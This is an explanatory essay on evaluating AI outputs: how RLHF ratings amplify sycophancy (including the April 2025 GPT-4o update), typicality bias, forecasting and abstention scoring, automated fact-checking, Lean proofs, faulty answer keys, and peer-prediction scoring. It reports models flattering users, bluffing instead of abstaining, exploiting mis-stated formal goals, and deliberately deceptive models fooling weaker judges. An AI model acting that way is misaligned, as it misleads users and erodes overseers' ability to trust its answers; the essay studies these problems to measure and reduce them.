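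*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often a model made explicitly positive claims about a feature when the truth was negative or unknown. After RLHF, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the truth was negative, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when it was unknown. This means the model's claims tracked the truth less well after RLHF, unless positive claims also became far more common when the truth was positive.

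### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened with ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

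The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI's standard evaluations also looked good, but they did not measure sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The OpenAI case is more realistic than any experiment, but it doesn't isolate a cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment. Nor does the case show that human judgement failed in general. Experienced testers who spent a lot of time with the model noticed a problem, but quick approval from users outweighed their doubts.

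### When ratings favour agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training should make a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Suppose the starting model agrees with a mistaken user with probability $p$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over its correcting ones. The formula for the trained model implies that the probability of agreement changes by

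$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If every agreeing answer gets one extra point and $\beta=1$, a model that agreed 20% of the time before training will agree 40% of the time afterward, but one that agreed 1% of the time will reach only about 3%. Moderate training pressure therefore has fairly little effect on models that reliably give correct answers whatever the user believes.

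Very light training makes agreement more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones, and less common if their average is lower. These averages depend on how strongly raters prefer one answer to another as well as how often. Suppose a model corrects the user half the time, always with the same answer, and otherwise gives one of ten equally likely agreeing answers. Raters prefer nine of these to the correction 60% of the time, but they prefer the tenth, which is absurd, only 1% of the time. The absurd answer lowers the average reward for agreement to just below the reward for the correction, so very light training makes agreement slightly less common. With $\beta=1$, training nearly eliminates the absurd answer and makes the other nine more common, and agreement rises from 50% to 57%.

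Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a user's mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions, then had a model write 64 answers to each that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On about 30% to 40% of the questions, the endorsing answers had the higher average score.

They then tested whether this predicts behaviour by having a model write several answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the model agreed more often on prompts where agreement scored higher and less often on the others. So optimising these rewards made the model more truthful on most prompts and less truthful on a large minority. This is indirect evidence about raters, because the scores also include the reward models' own errors.

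Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, because that person may prefer answers that confirm their own beliefs. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts. The paper does not test the conjecture, but if it is right, developers could reduce sycophancy by having someone else rate the answers.

Another remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. If $m_1 > m_0$, the smallest penalty that keeps training from making such agreement more common is $\beta\ln(m_1/m_0)$. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

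### Familiar text and a narrower range of outputs

Familiarity is another cue that can raise ratings. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting preference typicality bias and model it by adding a term to the reward:

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_0(y\mid x).$$

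Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how well the answer does its job, $\pi_0$ is a model trained only to predict text, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (The full version also has a noise term, which cancels out.) If $\alpha$ is positive, raters prefer the more predictable of two equally good answers.

To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers used HelpSteer, a collection of responses rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, they tested whether the more predictable response was rated more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in predictability to one above it raised a response's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

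Predictable text may also be clearer or better organised, even when the pairs are matched on correctness, so some of the measured bias could be a reasonable preference. In four other datasets, the preferred response was the more predictable one in about 52% to 62% of pairs, but those comparisons did not control for correctness, and in one dataset GPT-4 made the choices.

Putting the biased reward into the formula for the trained model gives

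$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta},\qquad\gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

An exponent $\gamma$ above 1 shifts probability toward the answers that were already more likely. Suppose a model tells four equally good jokes about coffee with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. With $\gamma=3$, the probabilities become 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%, and the entropy falls from 1.85 to 1.28 bits, even if no rater dislikes the fourth joke.

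The estimates of $\alpha$ don't show how large $\gamma$ is in practice, because Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. For a 100-token response, the same preference corresponds to an $\alpha$ in the formula that is a hundred times smaller than their estimate. The argument that ratings narrow a model's outputs still holds, but the size of the effect has to be measured in trained models.

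Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of outputs from Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model with public versions from each stage of training. They had each version write many continuations of the same poems and scored how much the continuations differed in meaning. Diversity was 45.4% for the original model, 20.8% after it learned to imitate example responses, and 10.8% after direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Training on preferences roughly halved diversity, but the earlier stage, which used no preference ratings, had already more than halved it.

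Results from other research differ on that earlier stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which imitation preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. It also cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that imitation can leave a model's outputs either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. Typicality bias is probably one of several causes of narrow outputs.

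At least some of the lost variety can be recovered. After preference training, Tulu 3 kept about 67% of its original diversity when Zhang and colleagues asked for several responses with a probability for each, compared with 24% when they asked for a single response.

Less variety is harmless on a factual question if the remaining answer is true, but the most familiar answer may be a popular misconception. If the starting model gives the misconception 60% of the time and the truth 40%, an exponent of 3 raises the misconception to 77%. The true answer would then need about $0.8\beta$ more reward than the false one just to restore the original odds. A tester who samples the model repeatedly and treats disagreement as a sign of doubt would also see less disagreement, even though the model had learned nothing new about the question.

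## The view that outputs should be checked against outcomes, answer keys and formal proof

When Wen and colleagues rewarded their model for correct answers instead of convincing ones, it became more accurate and misled its evaluators less. People who favour outside checks argue from results like this that if events, a reference answer or a proof checker can settle a claim, asking for someone's impression of it only adds error. A confident tone can sway a rater, but it doesn't affect whether a forecast matches an election result. The same checks can also measure calibration.

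The argument is hard to fault wherever a trustworthy check exists, so most of the disagreement is about how often one does.

### Forecasts scored after the event

A forecast about next month is a clean test because nobody can look up the answer. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has 500 questions in each round. A program generates half of them from databases of figures such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and similar forecasting sites. Once the outcomes are known, the benchmark computes Brier scores (lower is better).

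Raw Brier scores are unfair to anyone who gets hard questions. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions ask whether the sun will rise. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked through the benchmark's code and found that the difficulty of a market question is the market's own Brier score on the day forecasts are due. Let $d$ be a forecaster's average penalty minus the market's on the same questions, and let $C$ be the market's average penalty over the whole pool. The published index is then

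$$100\left(1-\sqrt{C+d}\right).$$

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. In August 2026, $C$ was 0.0769. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predictions, had beaten the market by 0.0173, which gives them an index of 75.6.

AI systems have quickly caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with the superforecasters' 0.081. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked slightly above them.

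"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weak claim when the human sample is this small. Thirty-nine superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the comparison sets constantly improving machines against two-year-old human forecasts. The institute concedes that its statistical extrapolation gets less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026.

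Dominus raises a different problem. Every forecaster sees a recent market price alongside each market question, so a model can do fairly well by repeating it. ForecastBench ran its own baseline models both with and without the price:

| Forecaster, on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| Baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| Baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, copied unchanged | 70.9 |
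| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Outcomes show which forecasts were accurate but not where the accuracy came from. Nearly all of the baseline models' apparently moderate skill, an index of 68, came from a price in the prompt, and they would have done better to copy that price. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the price they had seen, and none scored clearly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters do beat the price if each is tested alone, which seems fair because other people had singled them out beforehand.

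Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids a stale human baseline by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus bases these points on the logarithmic score, so a 20-point lead means the professionals gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, on a geometric average, and a 0.26-point lead means about 0.3% more. The summer gap is far too small to be statistically significant, though four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus tournament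 in August. In late 2026, then, the best AI systems and the best people forecast about equally well.

Waiting for events is slow, so researchers often test models on questions that have already resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that several papers claiming that AI beats superforecasters rely on such tests. But a model may have learned the outcome in training or may find it while searching the web, and the test would then measure memory or search instead of forecasting.

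### Rewarding "I don't know"

Answers about settled facts can be checked immediately, but the usual scoring encourages guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so declining to answer is never the best choice, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit. They argue that optimising models for such tests teaches them to bluff, much as exams teach students to.

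Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer is right with probability $p$ then expects

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but that penalty belongs to a threshold of two thirds.) A model that is 80% sure expects $0.8-0.2\times3=0.2$ points and should answer. A model that is 60% sure expects $-0.6$ and should abstain.

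Suppose two models each know 60 answers out of 100. One abstains on the other 40 questions, and the other guesses and gets 10 of them right:

| Marking | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 60 | 70 |
| 3 points off for a wrong answer | 60 | −20 |

This rule is closely related to the Brier score. Rescale the points so that a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one costs $t$, and ask the question at every threshold from 0 to 1. If the model gives its answer whenever the threshold is below $p$, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its total is

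$$\int_0^p (y-t)\,dt=\tfrac12\left[y-(p-y)^2\right].$$

The only part that depends on $p$ is half the Brier penalty. A tester can therefore check a model's calibration without asking it for probabilities, by varying the threshold and observing when the model stops answering. Kalai and colleagues call the property this test measures "behavioural calibration".

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, already allows abstention. Its main index takes off as much for a wrong answer as it gives for a right one, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. This is the share of questions on which a model guessed, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. The figures below come from two of its posts, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*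 (November 2026):

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The spread suggests that current methods don't force a leading model to guess. But the rate can mislead, because it leaves out the questions that a model gets right. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and the other 5 wrongly has a rate of 100%. A model that answers 40 correctly, gets 6 wrong and leaves 54 unanswered has a rate of 10%, even though it gives one more false answer. A model that never answers has a perfect rate of zero, so the rate is only meaningful alongside accuracy.

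### Checking long answers claim by claim

Most answers people ask for are longer than a name or a date, and no answer key lists every claim a page of text might contain. In 2024 Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method called SAFE, in which a language model checks an answer using a search engine. The model splits the answer into single claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "she" with a name. It drops claims that are irrelevant to the question, then runs several Google searches for each remaining claim and decides whether the results support it.

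Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with crowdworkers who had labelled about 16,000 claims for an earlier project, and the two agreed on 72% of the claims. Wei and colleagues then reviewed 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE on 76 and with the crowdworkers on 19. If those 100 were typical, then counting only the disagreements, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of all claims and the crowdworkers on about 23%. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much.

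The comparison somewhat favors SAFE, because the crowdworkers had worked from Wikipedia pages, while SAFE and the researchers could search the whole web. Nobody rechecked the claims on which SAFE and the crowdworkers agreed, so both figures leave out any mistakes they shared. Still, the comparison is decent evidence that a cheap automatic search can replace hurried human fact-checking.

Counting the share of supported claims would favour very short answers, since a model can be perfectly accurate by saying almost nothing. Wei and colleagues therefore chose a number $K$ of true claims that a reader might want. If an answer contains $S$ supported claims and $N$ unsupported ones, they combine

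$$P=\frac{S}{S+N}\quad\text{and}\quad R=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right)$$

into the score $2PR/(P+R)$. With $K=50$, an answer with 10 claims, all of them supported, scores 0.33, and an answer with 50 claims, 40 of them supported, scores 0.80. Whether the second answer really is better depends on what the ten false claims are about, which the formula ignores.

VeriScore, by Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), extracts only claims that a search could verify, because long answers also contain advice, opinions and hypothetical examples. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Meta used automatic fact-checking as a training reward. When they rewarded factual precision alone, the model learned to give less detailed and less relevant answers. After they added rewards for detail and relevance, the share of false claims fell by an average of 23 percentage points across six benchmarks. A check that works well for measurement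 can evidently still fail as a training target. Human ratings fail as a target too, but by rewarding persuasive falsehoods rather than bland answers.

Checking claims separately also misses what an answer leaves out. A biography that reports someone's conviction but omits the successful appeal could pass every check. Checking claims with a search engine works poorly for misconceptions that most websites repeat.

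### Formal proof

In mathematics, a program can check the whole argument. A proof assistant accepts proofs written in a formal language, where each step must follow from axioms or earlier steps by a fixed rule. Lean, the proof assistant used most often in AI mathematics, checks every step with a small core program called the kernel. The argument's style and its author's reputation don't affect the check. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, barring a bug in the kernel, which is a guarantee that even specialist referees can't give.

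The Xena Project, which encourages mathematicians to use Lean, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the papers OpenAI released in October came with computer-checkable proof code. People still have to read the proofs in the remaining papers, of which there are roughly 400.

The share will probably grow, because models are getting good at translating proofs. *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model completed 49 of 56 research-level translation tasks in a benchmark from the testing firm Vals AI. One of these was a theorem that Agata Smoktunowicz published in 2006, which says that a certain measure of how fast an algebraic system grows can't lie strictly between 2 and 3. The published proof needed three theorems that were missing from Lean, so the model found another route. The check by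 Lean's kernel was enough to establish that the new route worked, which a human referee might have needed a long time to confirm.

Because a formal proof can be checked without an answer key, a test can even use unsolved problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected 68 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model succeeds by proving or disproving one of them in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), with a budget of $300 for each attempt. Epoch AI (2026), the research institute that runs the benchmark, has since listed 17 of the problems as solved by anyone, with or without AI.

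Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim. Eigner and colleagues' point about translation is important here because the mistakes can be very small. For example, the twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Someone might formalise it as "for every $N$ there are two different primes $p$ and $q$ above $N$ with $p-q\le2$". If $p$ and $q$ are natural numbers, Lean evaluates $11-101$ as 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. Any two primes with $p<q$ therefore satisfy the condition. A model could prove this statement in a few lines, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof, even though it would not be evidence for the twin prime conjecture.

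Formalisation greatly reduces the human task, because reading a statement and its definitions takes much less work than refereeing a proof. People must still check that the statement is right, and training a model to produce accepted proofs can reward it for exploiting a faulty one. Few claims outside mathematics and software have a formal version.

### When the answer key is wrong

People who write answer keys make more mistakes than one might expect. Professional mathematicians wrote and vetted the very difficult problems in FrontierMath. On June 12, 2026, after an AI-assisted review, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of them. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. In the hardest tier, 19 of the original 50 problems had errors.

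Such errors in the answer keys lower the best models' scores most. If a third of the keys are wrong, a model that solves every problem scores about 67%, and another model can score higher only by matching some of the wrong answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the corrected version of the hardest tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Physics benchmarks have had similar trouble. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited physicists to re-examine answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. On the three benchmarks with questions from public sources, the question, the answer key or the grading program was at fault in 148 of the 152 cases. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt6)$ because the key had $\sqrt6P/18$, which is equal to it. On HLE-Physics, a set of expert-written questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from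 47.3% to 78.7% after the corrections, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the physicists also discarded 86 of the 202 questions.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) designed the format of *TheoPhysEval* more carefully. They collected 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading expert about a day or less, and made the answers numerical so that a program could compare them without interpreting formulas. One question, for example, gives a material's refractive index and other constants and asks for the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions would turn into light. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right when it could search the web, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Several of its answers had at first been marked wrong because of mistakes in the human solutions. Two other questions didn't fully specify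 their conventions, so the answer key has to accept more than one answer.

People also look for errors in an answer key mostly where a model disagrees with it. On four of their six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. If 10 of 100 keys are wrong, and the model answers 7 of those questions correctly but repeats the key's mistake on the other 3, an audit of the disagreements will correct only the 7. The model's corrected score will still be three points too high. The risk grows if question writers use models to help find the answers, as some of TheoPhysEval's contributors did.

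When a model disagrees with an answer key, both can be wrong. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians. An AI review flagged 16 of them, which led to 12 revisions and 3 removals. Later runs exposed four more wrong answers in the key. Stump and colleagues changed three to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given, and the fourth to one that neither they nor the model had previously proposed.

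The objection shows that answer keys still depend on human judgement, but it isn't a good argument for going back to ratings. Someone who disputes a key can produce a derivation that others can check, and a correction then applies to every model tested afterwards. A mistaken preference rating rarely gets that kind of review. An expert can also spend a day on one question and use the answer to check thousands of outputs, while a rater has to judge each output afresh, usually within minutes.

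### Questions that no outcome settles

A right final answer doesn't show that the reasoning was right, and many valuable outputs have no final answer. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists reach a definite calculation only after they have constructed a theory, asked a good question about it and turned that question into something they can calculate. An answer key can check only the calculation. By October 2026 AI agents had near-perfect scores on the calculations but had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own.

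For other questions, the outcome arrives too late or only once. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the rate of respiratory infections in the United States was to halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The outcome in 2040 will hardly distinguish the two systems. Even if 7% were exactly right, about 3,200 similar questions would have to resolve before the expected difference between the systems' Brier scores reached two standard errors.

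Questions about causes are even harder to check. Suppose a government wants to know whether a spending law would reduce unemployment. If the law passes, a tester can score forecasts of what unemployment would be in that case. But legislators are more likely to pass such a law when the economy is getting worse, so an accurate forecaster may predict higher unemployment with the law than without it, even if the law helps. Nobody observes what would have happened to the same economy under the other decision.

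Astral Codex Ten suggests asking AI forecasters for the causal estimate anyway and trusting them because of their record on questions that did resolve. It is uncertain how far that record applies to other questions. The same two systems put the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, with a particular method of verification, at 1% and 2.2%. The post's author, whose own movement was putting money and energy into such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside what these systems are good at.

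## The view that answers can be scored by the information they share

When no outcome settles a question, answers can be checked another way if several people or models have answered independently. Suppose two critics who have never met review the same film. Either review helps a reader predict the other if both critics watched the film, but helps much less if one of them made the review up. Proponents of peer prediction therefore score an answer by how much it helps to predict other answers to the same question.

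As with outside checks, a persuasive manner earns nothing unless it also helps to predict what someone else wrote.

### Surprisingly common answers

The simplest score of this kind would reward agreement, but then people who expect to be in a minority would do better by hiding their view. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian Truth Serum to avoid this. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) gives the example of an academic reviewer who says whether a journal should publish a draft and how likely other reviewers are to recommend publication.

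If $\bar x_k$ is the share of respondents who give answer $k$, and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted, everyone who gives answer $k$ receives an information score of

$$\log_2\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}.$$

This is positive when the answer is more common than people predicted. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose a survey asks whether people dislike chocolate, and everyone starts out thinking it equally likely that 10% or 40% of people do. A person who dislikes chocolate should then lean toward the higher figure and predict 34%, while a person who likes it should predict 22%. With many honest respondents, the information scores in bits are:

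| True share who dislike chocolate | Score for "I dislike it" | Score for "I like it" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.20 | 0.23 |
| 40% | 0.61 | −0.28 |

Someone who dislikes chocolate gives the 40% case a probability of 80%, and so expects to score 0.25 bits for telling the truth and −0.18 bits for lying. Telling the truth has the higher expected score even though this person expects to be in the minority.

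The method has worked on people. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes questionnaires that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The score heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise these, and paying people according to their scores made them more truthful.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy later turned the idea into a rule for combining votes, which chooses the answer that is more popular than voters predicted. Suppose 60% of people say that Sydney is the capital of Australia and expect 90% to agree, while 40% correctly say it isn't but expect 70% to say it is. On average, people predict that 18% will answer "no". Since 40% do, the rule chooses "no" even though most people answered "yes". In tests on state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer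 errors than majority voting, MIT News reported in 2017.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the Bayesian Truth Serum to train a small language model. They took 800 true-or-false questions, added a user's opinion to each, and sampled groups of 64 responses to the same question. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true", and its Bayesian Truth Serum score served as the reward. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy when the user stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%, although the training did not use the correct answers.

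The theory may not explain this success. Two related scores that also make honesty a stable strategy failed to reduce sycophancy, while another that rewards rarer answers more succeeded. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rare answers reduced the sycophancy. Rare answers are not generally truer, so a model trained this way on other questions might not improve. Mytsyk and colleagues also trained each version only once.

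### Why distortion cannot raise the score

Prelec's proof assumes an unlimited number of respondents. In 2005 Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a version of peer prediction that works with few people and asks only for an answer. The organiser calculates what each answer implies about a peer's likely answer and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. This requires the organiser to know the prior, meaning the probability of each combination of answers before anyone responds.

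Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, showed that both methods reward mutual information. Using a respondent's answer to forecast a peer's answer improves the forecast's logarithmic score, on average, by the mutual information between the two answers. They proposed paying respondents for this quantity directly, estimating it over many similar questions so that the organiser doesn't need to know the prior.

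Their argument relies on the data processing inequality. Let $X$ be what one respondent observed, $Y$ a peer's answer, and $Z$ a report that the respondent produces from $X$, by any rule and with any amount of randomness. If nothing else connects $Z$ to $Y$, then

$$I(Z;Y)\le I(X;Y).$$

Altering a report can destroy information about $Y$ but can't create any. For example, suppose two inspectors each judge half of all products to be good, and their honest verdicts agree 80% of the time:

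| What the first inspector reports | Agreement | Mutual information, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The honest verdict | 80% | 0.28 |
| The verdict, reversed at random a quarter of the time | 65% | 0.07 |
| Always "good" | 50% | 0 |
| The verdict, always reversed | 20% | 0.28 |

Reversing every verdict loses no information, as with a model that is always wrong. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, in some settings, no truthful method that works without the prior can reward honest reports strictly more than reports that have been consistently relabelled in this way. The sycophancy training had the same ambiguity, since a model that inverted every answer would have received the same information score. In practice, a few questions with known answers would expose a complete inversion.

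### Source, target and expert

A long written answer is almost never repeated word for word, so nobody can estimate its probability by counting. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have a language model supply the probabilities. Each round of their method has three roles. The source is the model whose answer receives the score, the target is another model that answered the same question, and the expert is a model that predicts the target's answer. The source's score is

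$$\log_2 P(\text{target's answer}\mid\text{source's answer})-\log_2 P(\text{target's answer}).$$

Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.5 before reading the source's answer and 0.8 afterwards. The source earns $\log_2(0.8/0.5)=0.68$ bits. If the probability had fallen to 0.3, the source would have lost 0.74 bits. The participants take turns as source and target, and their scores add up over the rounds.

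The expert's prompt presents the source and target as two students, Alice and Bob. It contains three earlier questions with both students' answers, then a new question with Alice's answer only. The researchers compute the probability that the expert would write Bob's actual answer, then repeat the calculation with all of Alice's answers removed.

If everyone shares the same prior, honest answers and honest predictions form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning no participant can expect to gain by changing strategy alone. The data processing inequality also implies that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score.

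Models trained on different data won't share a prior. A second theorem therefore allows priors to differ within limits, provided they are independent draws from the same population. Honesty is then within $\epsilon$ of the best strategy, with probability $1-\delta$, if the numbers of participants and experts are each at least

$$\frac{16(I_0+L_0)}{\epsilon}\ln\left(\frac{I_0+L_0}{\epsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta}\right).$$

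Here $I_0$ limits how strongly one answer can predict another, $L_0$ limits how far the priors differ, and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible answers. For a four-option question with $I_0=L_0=1$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem doesn't guarantee its result, although fewer than 1,500 of each may be enough.

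In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Four copies of the standard model, one of which was instructed to deceive, then answered questions from 85 subjects. An expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. Training the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers restored most of its lost accuracy. Scores from a model acting as a judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

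Three of the four participants were honest, so the score might have rewarded answers for resembling the majority. To test this, the researchers ran evaluations with participants from different model families and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. Small experts could still distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones.

Qiu and colleagues also compared peer prediction with model judges as the participants grew larger than the expert or judge. When deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge identified honesty less accurately than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. They suggest that a weak expert can't predict what a strong target will say, so an honest source improves its predictions a lot and a deceptive one makes them much worse, while a strong expert depends less on the source.

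But judges did better at telling right answers from wrong ones once they were reasonably capable. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
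| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low even for useful scores, but their signs are still informative. With the largest expert, the correlation was negative, meaning that wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. A strong expert's independence from the source could explain a correlation near zero but not a negative one. The best judge also did better than the best peer-prediction expert, so this experiment supports using peer prediction only when no capable judge is available.

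Results also vary by subject. When Qiu and colleagues averaged scores and accuracy within each domain, the correlation between the averages was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Most of each score comes from the written reasoning, which runs to hundreds of words, rather than from the final answer. One mathematical solution is probably a better guide to the content of another than one essay is to the content of another essay.

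### Same source or different sources

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, avoid computing the probability of a text altogether. They show a language model, which they call a critic, two responses and ask whether both could have come from the same source, such as one news article. Some pairs do share a source, and the others combine responses to different sources. The score is

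$$\text{true positive rate}+\text{true negative rate}-1.$$

If the critic correctly identifies 90% of the matching pairs and 80% of the mismatched ones, the score is 0.7. If a model writes summaries so generic that they fit many articles, the critic might get only 60% of each kind right, for a score of 0.2. A critic that labels every pair "same source" gets 100% of the matching pairs right and 0% of the mismatched ones, for a score of zero.

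The best possible critic's average score would equal the total variation distance between matching and mismatched pairs. This distance measures dependence on a scale from 0 to 1 and also obeys the data processing inequality. Any other critic scores lower on average, so a poor critic tends to underestimate shared information rather than overestimate it.

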